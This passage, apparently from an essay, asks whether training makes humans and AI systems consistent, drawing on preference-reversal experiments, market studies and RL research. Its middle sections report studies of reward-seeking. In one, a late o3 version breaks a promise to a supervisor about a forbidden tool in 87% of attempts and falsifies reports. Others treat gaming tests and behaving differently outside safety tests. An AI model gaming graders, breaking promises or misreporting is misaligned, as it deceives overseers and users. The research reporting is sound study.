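The direction of the price change doesn't show whether someone has learned general consistency or has learned to distrust long shots, because either would lead them to lower the price of the long shot. The safer bet never pays more than £4, so the student who priced it at £3 and the long shot at £5 can't sensibly raise its price above £5. If she trusts her choice of the safer bet, she has to lower the price of the long shot.

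In Cherry and Shogren's follow-up, people who had been through real or hypothetical money pumps also tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes outside the preference-reversal task, where they had no second bet to compare. They seem to have learned to value long shots less, and that may have been the right thing to learn. Loomes and colleagues point out that people usually avoid risk when choosing between lotteries, yet their students on average priced the long shot above its average payout of £3.42. A cautious person who asks £5.39 for it would probably take £4 for certain instead if offered the choice. Lowering her price to what the bet is really worth to her removes the conflict with the safer bet and with every sure amount between that value and £5.39.

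A narrow correction can therefore repair many untested conflicts, as correcting a score did in the trading agents with shared scores, but it may not repair conflicts with a different cause. Someone who learns to ask a lower price for long-shot bets could still make the Allais choices, or prefer one city to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Market experience can even create new inconsistencies. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, had people bid in repeated auctions and found that they strongly tended to reduce their bids after bad outcomes. The usual preference reversal disappeared after a certain amount of experience, but further experience produced the opposite reversal, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet.

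A simple rule shows how this could happen. Suppose people start with prices of £5 for the long shot and £3 for the safer bet, and cut a bet's price by a tenth each time it loses. In ten plays of each, the long shot loses about eight times and the safer bet about twice, so the prices fall to about £2.15 and £2.43. People who prefer the safer bet are now consistent, but those who prefer the long shot were consistent at the start and no longer are. The price cuts don't depend on people's choices, so they continue even after prices and choices agree. An experimenter who stopped at the right moment would see few reversals and might wrongly conclude that people had learned to be consistent.

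Braga and colleagues conclude that market experience changed behaviour in their experiments but didn't generally make it more consistent with standard theory. Kim and Hoffman found in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* that people's prices can change without any trading. Participants watched the lotteries being played before making any decisions. Those who then chose the safer bet set a higher average selling price for it than for the long shot. The usual reversals became less common, although they still outnumbered the opposite kind. Part of what people learn from experience is evidently how often a long shot loses, and they can learn this without being penalized.

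### Markets without a money pump

Ehmke and Shogren (2008), in *Experimental methods for environment and development economics*, argue that people become more rational when institutions reward consistent choices and punish inconsistent ones. Preference reversal is one of the anomalies they say weaken or vanish in a market setting. Loomes and colleagues are more cautious, because ordinary markets don't work like the money-pump experiments. They write that people meet obvious money pumps mainly in confidence tricks, and probably protect themselves by ignoring unsolicited offers rather than by making their preferences consistent.

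So they tested the effect of a market in which nobody deliberately exploits the participants. Students traded in groups of five or seven, and the middle price they named became the market price. In a buying auction, those who bid more than the market price bought the bet at that price. Each auction ran six times in a row, and after each round students learned the market price and whether they had traded.

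An auction of this kind penalizes only some mistakes. Take a student who bids £6 for a bet that is worth £4 to her:

- If the market price is £5, she buys the bet and is £1 worse off.
- If it is £3, she buys the bet for £1 less than it's worth to her, as she would have with an honest bid.
- If it is £7, she doesn't buy, and her mistake costs nothing.

We should therefore expect people to correct a mistake when the price falls between their bid and what the bet is worth to them. Their other mistakes are like untested incoherences and could persist indefinitely.

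Loomes and colleagues looked at two inconsistencies. One was preference reversal, and the other was the gap between the price a student asked for a bet and the price the same student would pay for it. Only the gap shrank much:

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between asking price and bid, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap between asking price and bid, safer bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
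| Chose the safer bet, asked more for the long shot | 49 students | 42 students |
| Chose the long shot, asked more for the safer bet | 10 students | 19 students |
| Chose the safer bet, bid more for the long shot | 39 students | 41 students |
| Chose the long shot, bid more for the safer bet | 10 students | 12 students |

With asking prices, the usual reversals became slightly less common, but the opposite ones increased by more, so the total rose from 59 to 61. With bids, the total rose from 49 to 53. Students whose prices were close to the market price did no better, although the market should correct their mistakes most reliably. In round 6, 29% of students whose asking prices for both bets were within 50p of the market price showed the usual reversal, compared with 24% of all students.

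The difference between the two inconsistencies fits the account of penalties fairly well. A student who asks too much can miss a good sale, and one who bids too little can miss a good purchase. The market can therefore correct each price separately, which also closes the gap between them, much as training could have lowered the coffee program's harbour price without comparing it with the price in town. But the auctions never compare a student's prices with her choices. If she has no settled value for the long shot and works one out whenever someone asks for a price, she won't learn from the auction that her choices imply a lower price.

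Students made the choice only once, at the end, which is a weakness of the experiment. Loomes and colleagues doubt that repeating it would have reduced reversals, because in other experiments people either became more cautious over many such choices or didn't change much. Choosing the safer bet more often would have produced more reversals.

Their work also gives a reason to doubt some apparent improvements in earlier market experiments. People who aren't sure what something is worth may copy the last market price. In many auctions, that price is the second-lowest asking price, so copying it lowers asking prices. The long shot's price can fall further, so preference reversals can disappear without anyone becoming more consistent. The auction rules also matter. In an experiment with coffee mugs by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition when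 the second-best offer in a group of ten set the price, but grew when the ninth-best offer did. Braga and colleagues found little sign of such copying in their own auctions, so it can't explain every change in prices. But both copying and reacting to losses can change how often people reverse their preferences without their learning to be consistent.

### Learning to trade or leaving the market

Laboratory markets last about an hour, but the economist John List studied people with years of experience trading at sportscard shows. In his 2003 field study, the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among those who had traded most. Trading may teach consistency, or inconsistent people may lose money and leave, which would make the market more consistent without changing anyone in it. List ran a further experiment to separate these explanations and concluded that experience itself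 mattered.

Experience doesn't remove every inconsistency, however. In an earlier study, List found that even professional sportscard dealers sometimes valued a set of good cards more highly than the same set with some poorer cards added, when they saw only one of the two sets. This resembles the capuchins' indifference to an extra piece of food, but the dealers' valuations are harder to justify because they could have thrown the poorer cards away.

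List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tested whether trading cards makes children more consistent about snacks. At a shopping mall, children aged 6 to 18 received eleven sheets, each listing several combinations of juice boxes and bags of chips, and marked their favorite on each. Suppose a child picks one juice and four bags of chips on a sheet that also offers three juices and three bags. On another sheet, the child picks three juices and two bags, although one juice and four bags is available. These choices are inconsistent, because the second shows that the child prefers three juices and two bags to one juice and four, yet on the first sheet the child turned down the same three juices with an extra bag of chips in favor of one juice and four bags.

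Children who already traded sportscards averaged fewer than two such violations, while the other children at the mall averaged about four and a half. A sportscard market doesn't penalize inconsistent choices of snacks, so the consistency children learned by trading seems to have carried over to other choices, though perhaps consistent children were just more likely to take up trading.

To find out, List and Millimet gave some of the non-traders about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia and encouraged them to trade. Who got the gift depended on the hour at which they came to the mall. Seven months later, the children who returned made similar choices between gum and candy bars. Those who had received the gift and traded made 1.93 fewer violations than before, while those who had received no gift and stayed out of the market made 0.09 more. The improvement was concentrated among children who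 became regular traders:

| Children who returned | Number | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gift, became a regular trader | 19 | −3.58 |
| Gift, traded only the gift | 21 | −0.43 |
| Gift, never traded | 2 | about +5 |
| No gift, began trading anyway | 8 | about −4 |
| No gift, did not trade | 23 | +0.09 |

List and Millimet conclude that roughly half of the difference between traders and non-traders comes from learning and half from which children choose to trade. The evidence for learning is weaker than it looks. Which children got the gift depended on the hour of their visit, but the children chose whether to become regulars, and those whose judgement was already improving may have been the ones who stayed. A safer comparison is between all the children who got the gift and all those who didn't, whether or not they became regulars. In the table, violations fell by about 1.6 in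 the gift group and 1.0 in the other, a difference of only 0.6. When List and Millimet used the gift in this way to estimate the effect of trading, the estimates still suggested a benefit but weren't statistically significant. Only 104 of the original 277 children came back, which adds to the uncertainty.

If the effect is real, it is more impressive than the spillover to imaginary bears, because haggling over baseball cards has little in common with choosing snacks. It would also be large. List and Millimet estimate that entering the market reduced violations by about 1.3 among children whom the gift brought into it, while growing a year older reduced them by only about half of one. The result is promising, but so far it comes from a small group of children and is too uncertain to show that markets teach people to be consistent in general.

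### What inconsistency costs people in ordinary life

How strongly experience corrects an inconsistency depends on how much a person loses by it. Preference reversal can leave someone worse off even if nobody sets out to exploit it. Suppose the student who prices the long shot at £5 owns it and refuses an offer of £4. She prefers the safer bet to the long shot, yet she would sell the safer bet for £3. By that ranking, she has turned down £4 for something worth less than £3 to her. People may do the same with old cars and houses, but they would seldom discover that their preferences conflicted.

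Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that people who break rules such as transitivity end up poorer, unhealthier or otherwise worse off, and found very little. They regard this as a reason not to treat consistency as the test of good decisions. The finding also fits the view that most human incoherence survives because it is nearly harmless in the environments where people live. But some harm may have gone unmeasured, since psychologists who find preference reversals in students don't usually check the students' finances years later.

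Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, compared consistency with wealth in a large panel of Dutch households. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The amounts each account offered changed from one decision to the next. Choi and colleagues scored consistency by the share of their budget people would have to be wasting for their choices to make sense together. A score of 0.9, for example, means allowing for waste of up to 10%. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after Choi and colleagues adjusted for differences such as income and education.

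For a household with €100,000, that would be a difference of €15,000 to €19,000, a substantial loss if inconsistency causes it. The study can't establish that it does, because managing more money may make people more consistent, and careful people may both save more and pay more attention in experiments. List and Millimet offer a little evidence about losses in an actual market. When all the buyers were inexperienced, inconsistent children, prices soon settled where standard theory predicts, but the sellers got most of the gains from trade. When the buyers were experienced and consistent, the gains were split more equally. Because the two groups differed in both experience and consistency, the first group may have done worse because they were poor hagglers.

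The Dutch study and the review by Arkes and colleagues can be reconciled. A reversal between two particular lotteries might never cost a person money, while a general tendency to make conflicting decisions about money could affect every purchase and investment. If so, experience would do much more to correct the general tendency than to correct any single reversal, and people could become noticeably more consistent with money while still failing the laboratory tests that made preference reversal famous.

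## Do varied tasks make general consistency the cheapest solution?

People who expect consistency to spread often argue that a single general procedure should be easier to store and learn than hundreds of specialized ones. An agent with enough different tasks would then settle on the general procedure and be consistent even where nobody tests it. How much easier the general procedure is depends on how many tasks there are and how much they overlap.

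### What a ranking saves

An agent that stores a separate preference for each pair of goods needs one bit (a yes-or-no answer) per pair. Ten goods make 45 pairs, so it needs 45 bits. An agent that stores a ranking needs only enough bits to pick out one of the possible orders. Ten goods have 3,628,800 orders, so it needs about 22 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

| Goods | Bits for separate pairs | Bits for one ranking |
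|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,529 |

This comparison slightly favours the ranking, because it counts every pair in the table, including those that training never tests. If training covers only the nine neighbouring pairs from A to J, an agent can store nine answers and choose at random for the rest. That takes nine bits, ignoring those needed to label the pairs, which is fewer than the full ranking takes. The ranking takes fewer bits only once training tests more than about 22 of the 45 pairs. With 100 goods, the threshold is 525 of the 4,950 pairs, or 11%, and with 1,000 goods it is less than 2%. So the argument that consistency saves storage is weak when training tests few pairs and gets stronger as it tests more.

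Which goods are tested in each place also matters. If the harbour and the town each test all ten goods, one shared ranking takes 22 bits and two separate ones take 44. But suppose the harbour tests only A to E and the town only E to J. Separate rankings of those goods take about 16 bits together, less than a single ranking of all ten, which also has to specify how A compares with J. The solution that takes the fewest bits is then a conditional policy, which leaves the harbour ranking of F to J to chance. Saving bits therefore favours consistency where tasks overlap, but can favour separate procedures where they don't.

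Even the compact solution may contain a few conflicts. Naming one of 45 pairs takes about 5.5 bits, so an agent can store a ranking plus four exceptions in 44 bits, still slightly less than the table takes. With 100 goods, it can store about 360 exceptions and still use less than the table. An inconsistency that earns reward somewhere can therefore survive as an exception to the ranking.

All this assumes that the right answers share some structure. If the 45 correct choices had nothing to do with each other, no ranking could summarize them. The learner must also be inclined to connect situations. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models a trainer who prescribes what an agent does in some situations, while the agent adjusts a general bias that governs the others. Suppose a shop assistant gives discounts $10 too large in two branches, and his habit in the second moves halfway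 towards whatever he learns in the first. If the manager teaches him the right discount in the first branch, he still gives $5 too much in the second. If she teaches him to give discounts $2 too small, he is off by $2 in the first branch and $4 in the second. If harm equals the square of the error, total harm falls from 25 to 20.

Gao and Wolitzky find that over-correction of this kind is optimal when the trainer knows what forms the bias can take. If the bias could take any form, generalization has no value in their model. A lesson in one branch might then imply anything about the next, so the manager should train the assistant where his mistakes do the most harm.

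The learner must also be penalized for complexity, and storage imposes very little penalty on large neural networks. A network with a billion parameters, storing one bit in each, could hold the full table of pairwise choices for more than 44,000 goods. Training experience is more likely to be the limit, because an agent that relies on a table has to encounter every pair. The learner must also be able to find the compact solution, which isn't guaranteed. The small networks that learned to rank distant items did so only with weight decay.

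### How many environments does a general strategy need?

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, analyzes this competition for practice with a mathematical toy model. It examines when reinforcement learning will produce reward-seeking, an AI system's habit of reasoning about how to get reward and acting accordingly. Such reasoning could help in almost any training environment (a kind of task with its own scoring, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests). The alternative is a local skill, a good way of doing one kind of task without thinking about the scoring.

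In the model, each attempt at a task uses either the general strategy or the local skill. Training then changes three quantities in every environment:

- The share of attempts that use the general strategy rises when that strategy succeeds more often than the local skill, and falls when it succeeds less often.
- The success rate of the general strategy rises with practice, so it rises faster when the system uses the strategy more.
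- The success rate of the local skill rises with practice in the same way, and can also reach 100%.

The essay calls the speed at which practice improves a skill its learnability. In a single environment, the general strategy can take over in two ways. It may start with a higher success rate and become common before the local skill catches up, or it may start without a lead but improve so quickly with practice that it soon gains one. If the local skill catches up while the general strategy is still rare, both earn the same reward and the general strategy stays rare.

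More environments change the outcome through transfer, the part of an improvement in one environment that carries over to another. Suppose that each time training strengthens the general strategy in one environment, a tenth of the effect carries over to every other environment. With N environments, the strategy then gains strength

k = 1 + 0.1 × (N − 1)

times as fast as it would with one. That is twice as fast with 11 environments and 11 times as fast with 101.

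A rough calculation shows how this produces a critical number of environments. Let p be the share of attempts that use the general strategy, and let its lead be the difference between the two success rates. When p is small, typical RL methods increase it slowly, because the system rarely tries the strategy and because each update in its favour raises a small p less than a larger one. As a result, p grows at a rate of roughly k × p² × lead, for some constant k, which means 1/p falls at a rate of roughly k × lead.

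Suppose that local skills don't transfer, and that the general strategy's lead over them, added up over the time they take to catch up, comes to 10. The general strategy then takes off only if 10k is greater than 1/p, where p is its starting share of attempts. If it starts at 1%, k must be at least 10, which takes 91 environments. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs 991 environments, and at 0.01% it needs 9,991. Enough variety can therefore make the strategy win, however rare it is at first. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in its own model, where the critical number of environments plotted against the starting share is roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

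The essay also simulates environments that differ in difficulty and in their similarity to each other. The general strategy still benefits from variety, provided it succeeds more often on average and doesn't transfer worse than local skills. Both conditions are assumptions, and the essay acknowledges that some of its other assumptions are unrealistic. For example, in the model, improving local skill at a task doesn't help an attempt that begins with reasoning about reward, although both attempts may need the same knowledge of programming. A commenter objects that the model leaves out the resources that skills require, and that if a reward-seeker needs the local skill anyway, the system might do better to improve that skill directly. Another commenter thinks that motives tied to a particular context may make the best strategies there easier to find.

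The model gives a less encouraging result if a single price for a tin of coffee takes the place of reward-seeking. When each training day has one market, and both the single price and the local price work there, the single price has no advantage. The share of decisions that use it then doesn't grow, whether there are ten markets or ten thousand. It gains an advantage only where the local prices are still poor, as on a first visit to a new market. Having many tasks is therefore not enough, because the agent has to keep meeting tasks that it hasn't yet learned to do separately.

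Developers can bring this about by spreading a fixed amount of training over more tasks. In *Physics of RL*, training continues until nothing is left to learn, so every added environment brings extra practice. In reality, computing power is limited. Teun van der Weij and colleagues address this limit with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework they introduce in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, much as Soubki and colleagues did with the Price equation. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

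A simple calculation makes the prediction plausible. Suppose training consists of a million attempts, and a local skill takes 500 attempts to learn. With 100 environments, the system gets 10,000 attempts at each and learns every local skill, but with 100,000 environments it gets only ten at each and learns none. A strategy that applies everywhere can be learned from all million attempts in both cases. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several kinds of RL training. But the framework could correctly explain how traits spread without implying that the winning general strategy is to have consistent preferences.

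### A general strategy in a real training run

Reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching a model, because a model that does what its developers want acts the same as one that does what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, a choice that doesn't affect how the code runs. The other copy learned the reverse.

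If 70% of the first copy's programs then use single quotation marks and only 20% of the second copy's do, the grader has an advantage of 50 percentage points. Telling each model about two parties with opposite wishes matters because a model that learned only what the grader likes might otherwise assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests.

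Højmark and colleagues then applied it to four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of one long RL run. The run included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a made-up European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so RL had not simply made the model more responsive to authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and they don't know why.

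They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

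The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

These results are fairly good evidence that RL can produce a general strategy that governs choices that were never scored in training. The late model had presumably never been rewarded for believing an invented memo about quotation marks. But the four versions differed in how long they had been trained, and Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the number of environments. More training could make a model more reward-seeking even if the variety of environments has no effect.

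The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. *Physics of RL* would predict this if Olmo's training fell below the critical number of environments. We would also expect it if the theory were wrong and something particular to o3's training had caused the effect. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to predict how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to appear, then train copies of one model on different numbers of environments with the same total compute.

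### From remembered tasks to a general method

In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues did an experiment of that kind on a much simpler problem. They trained transformers on prompts that each contained pairs of inputs and outputs following a hidden linear rule. The transformer had to predict the output for a new input. The number of different rules in training varied from one transformer to the next.

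A network can solve this problem by remembering the rules from training and working out which one applies. Suppose it has met only rules that multiply the input by 1, 2 or 5. If the new rule multiplies by 3, the network will choose 2, the nearest multiplier it remembers, and predict 20 for an input of 10 instead of 30. It can also solve the problem by learning a general method of fitting a line to the examples, which works for any multiplier.

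Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on few rules behaved as though they were choosing among remembered ones. Above a threshold number of rules, the networks behaved much like ridge regression, a standard statistical method for fitting lines, and could handle rules they had never seen. Training had not rewarded them for handling new rules, so the added variety had led it to favor the general method on the old ones.

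Two studies from 2025 suggest why this happens and why the general method may not last. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues could predict much of a network's behaviour by treating it as a weighted mixture of the remembering method and the general one. The weights depended on how well each method fitted the training data and how complex it was. Remembering becomes more complex as the number of rules grows, so variety favours the general method. But as training continues, fit matters more relative to complexity, which favours remembering because it fits the training data better. Liam Carroll and colleagues found that networks trained on an intermediate number of rules first learned something like ridge regression and later replaced it with methods specialized to their training rules. The networks that learned to rank distant items and then got worse at it may be a similar case.

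Companies also change the tasks while a model is training. A commenter on *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a 2026 essay about such training, describes an experiment in which the set of linear rules changed over time. Some networks learned the general method, which works for both past and future rules. Others kept replacing the rules they had memorized with the latest ones, and slower changes made this more likely. A training run can therefore include many different tasks overall but too few at any one time for the network to learn the general method.

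These experiments support the premise that variety can replace many separate procedures with one. But none of them involved preferences, and a wrong prediction isn't an incoherence. Linear rules are also an unusually favourable case, because a short, exact method covers all of them. It is much less obvious that such a method exists for everything people ask of an AI system.

### What a capable agent must know

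In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about much broader abilities. They showed that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could recover the model from the agent's choices alone.

The proof works by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. Someone asks it to push the door 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, "the door opens at most k times" and "the door opens more than k times". An agent that is good at achieving goals picks the likelier one. If k is 10, it should pick "more than", and if k is 50, it should pick "at most". It switches when k is close to 30, so its choices reveal the 30% probability. The same procedure recovers the chance of every result of every action in every situation.

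The recovered model is more accurate when the agent fails less often and can handle longer goals. Its error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can see which one it is in and get from any of them to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between them don't change. It doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only single-step goals, since that agent may succeed without such a model.

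This is a strong argument that capability requires somewhat consistent beliefs. If the robot's choices implied a 30% chance of the door opening when pursuing one goal and 60% when pursuing another, it would do badly at at least one of them. So an agent that succeeds at all such goals can't have large conflicts among the beliefs those goals depend on.

The theorem doesn't constrain the agent's preferences, because someone else supplies the agent's goals. A trading program might have exact information about today's tin prices in every market and how they will change tomorrow, and still use two conflicting prices for a tin. That information would help it buy at the harbour and sell in town more efficiently, so it might lose money faster. If its owner gave it the single goal of ending the day with as much money as possible, it would have to stop using conflicting prices, but that consistency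 would come from the owner's goal.

Real agents don't succeed at every possible goal, so we also need to know what narrower training preserves. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, answers this for models that predict the next word. Suppose a model has to predict "yes" or "no" in two equally common states of the world, and "yes" is correct 90% of the time in one state and 10% of the time in the other. A model that tracks the state has an average loss of 0.47 bits per prediction. A model that doesn't can do no better than predicting 50%, which gives a loss of 1 bit, or 0.53 more. If one word in a thousand depends on the state in this way, the extra loss averages about 0.0005 bits per word.

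Dalla Riva proves that a model can reach the lowest possible loss only if it keeps every distinction that affects its predictions in training. The simplest model that reaches this loss keeps only those distinctions. A model under pressure to be simple first loses distinctions that improve its predictions very little, such as one worth 0.0005 bits.

This helps consistency when the distinction was pointless. If the market a tin is in never affects the score, the simplest program ignores the market when it values tins, so it uses one price in every market. But if nothing in training showed that stale coffee is worth less than fresh, the simplest program ignores freshness too, and will consistently overpay for stale coffee. Simplicity removes untested distinctions, including any that will be needed later. Dalla Riva's result also concerns the best possible loss, and doesn't show that ordinary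 training finds the simplest model.

### When separate procedures win

Separate procedures have the advantage when tasks pull in different directions and the agent can easily tell them apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* sets out three possibilities:

- If the same skills help in all the tasks, training tends to produce one mechanism that works everywhere.
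- If the tasks conflict and are easy to distinguish, training tends to produce a conditional policy, with specialized procedures and something that selects among them.
- If the tasks conflict and are hard to distinguish, each phase of training partly overwrites the one before.

The trading program can price a tin differently at the harbour and in town only if it can distinguish the two markets. If its developers hid every sign of the location, it would have to price a tin the same way in both. So developers might get more consistency by making training environments harder to distinguish, but this could also hide information the program needs.

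Whether two tasks conflict can depend on how developers describe them. The essay gives the example of a model that earns reward for code that passes the available tests but doesn't work. Rewarding such code conflicts with other training to be helpful, so the model may develop separate habits for the two. If the instructions explicitly ask for code that only needs to pass those tests, the model is doing what the user asked, and one helpful disposition can produce both behaviors.

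A commenter doubts that a conditional policy would arise as easily as the essay suggests. If developers finish one kind of training before they start the next, the model never needs a way to choose between procedures, because the latest one is always right. It learns to choose only if the two kinds of training alternate or overlap. The reply is that AI companies plausibly do alternate, for instance between RL and training on written examples. The essay offers its scheme as a best guess and reports no experiments of its own. If the guess is right, a model might behave well in all situations that resemble its safety tests and behave differently elsewhere, without being aware of the difference.

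In the early 1990s, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby made a more sweeping case for specialized mechanisms. They argued that natural selection should have given people many mental mechanisms for particular problems, because a general one would do worse at nearly all of them. What counts as success differs from problem to problem. A sibling may be an excellent ally but is a bad choice of mate, so a single rule for choosing companions would get one of these choices wrong. An individual often can't learn the right rule from experience either, since the effects of inbreeding, for example, show up only in the next generation. And a mechanism with no built-in guidance has too many possibilities to consider, since even ten decisions with ten options each make ten billion sequences.

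This is a good argument against a mind that starts with nothing but a general method of learning. But a mind with many mechanisms, like one with many motives, can still be coherent. The mechanisms can conflict when they draw on the same resource. Suppose an animal's feeding mechanism gives up an hour of courtship for five berries, and its courtship mechanism gives up eight berries for an hour. An animal that makes both trades has the same time for courtship and three fewer berries. Selection would penalize this if it happened often, but could correct it by bringing the two exchange rates into line, without removing either mechanism.

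The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out in 1998 that specialized knowledge doesn't require specialized machinery. A single general reasoning process could use separate bodies of knowledge about food, relatives and danger. Cosmides and Tooby preferred specialized mechanisms, but their arguments fit this arrangement about as well. Large language models are some evidence that it can work, because one training method has taught them translation, programming and mathematics. Their success counts against the claim that a general learner must be helpless, though it doesn't show whether they have learned one procedure or many.

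### One rule for many graders

A procedure can also be completely general and still give conflicting results, if what it refers to changes from task to task. "Do what this grader wants" is such a procedure. A model that follows it doesn't need separate habits for coding, conversation and report-writing, because it can work out in each case what is likely to score well. This procedure might therefore be the simplest general solution to a varied set of tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that would all do extremely well in training, but adds that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

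Suppose the coffee program's harbour grader values a tin at $15 and its town grader values it at $10. A program that tries to score well with whichever grader is judging it will buy tins at $14 in the harbour and sell them at $11 in town. Its decisions are consistent within each market. But if both graders are at work on the same day, it loses its owner $3 on every tin, even though it follows the same rule in both markets.

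Whether the program is incoherent depends on its goal. If the goal is to have money and coffee, it has wasted $3 by its own standards. If the goal is only to score well, it has earned $1 from each grader and made no mistake, and the loss is entirely the owner's. A single grader who scored the whole day's trading would give the program a reason to use one price. The same distinction applies to the late version of o3, which kept its promises when it predicted that the grader would reward honesty and broke them when it predicted that the grader would reward finished work. It was very inconsistent about keeping promises, but it responded to graders more consistently than the early version did.

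## Are language models' preferences and beliefs consistent?

A large language model first learns to predict text by millions of writers. It then earns rewards for solving problems, writing programs and satisfying human or automated graders. This training covers many kinds of tasks but rarely compares one of the model's preferences with another. If a model prefers a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse, and a horse to a kayak, it will probably never lose reward for it. If only penalties remove incoherence, models should have many such cycles, but if varied tasks favour general consistency, capable models should have few.

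### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such circles in 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each event. Because 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on those where the model's preference was hardest to predict.

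They then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x 84% of the time. Preferences count as consistent here if utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the others.

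The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average of their prizes' values, as expected utility theory requires.

Training rarely includes questions like these, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that only direct penalties produce consistency. But the models may have copied much of this consistency from human writing. Nearly everyone who writes about such things prefers a cure for a disease to a pet parrot, and a model that predicts their writing well will learn that ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' rankings resemble each other more, and they suspect shared training text is the reason.

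One of their results suggests the opposite. When models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the larger models followed a hyperbolic discount curve more closely. Suppose a model divides the value of money t months away by 1 + 0.2t. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 next month, which it values at $958. But it prefers $1,150 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values these at $319 and $294. If it uses the same curve a year later, it will prefer the $1,000, so it might pay to choose the later sum and then pay again to switch back. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for this reversal, because every choice they offered included an immediate option.

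### Are the questions too easy?

A model forced to choose can appear to have a preference when it has none. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled A. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore count "always A" as indifference, and their utilities predict other choices better when they do. This is reasonable, but a model that is indifferent in this way could still lose money. If it also picked A at $2,900 and $3,100, a trader who always listed his own offer first could buy the model's car for $2,900 and sell it back for $3,100.

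Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the labels or put pages of computer code in front of them.

A more serious problem is that three random outcomes are usually easy to rank. Even a very inconsistent agent would put an asteroid strike, a kayak and $10 in order, because their values are so far apart. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making ladders of seven steps. A ladder might describe increasing protection for a rare bird. They then had models compare every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model passes on a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a better step over the statement less often than it chooses a worse one.

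On average, models passed 59.5% of the time, but when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. A model can therefore prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to a kayak, and the kayak to step 5, which is a circular preference.

The pass rate can both overstate and understate the problem. A model that chooses step 4 over the kayak 95% of the time and step 5 only 90% of the time fails, even though it usually prefers both to the kayak and its preferences aren't circular. A ladder that loses every comparison passes, because its seven win rates are all zero and so never fall. Most failures were small dips in an otherwise rising win rate. The test gives good reason to think that circular preferences are more common among close alternatives than Mazeika and colleagues' 1% figure suggests, but it doesn't show that 40% of preferences are circular.

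Size didn't reliably help. The table shows pass rates for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without time to reason before answering:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
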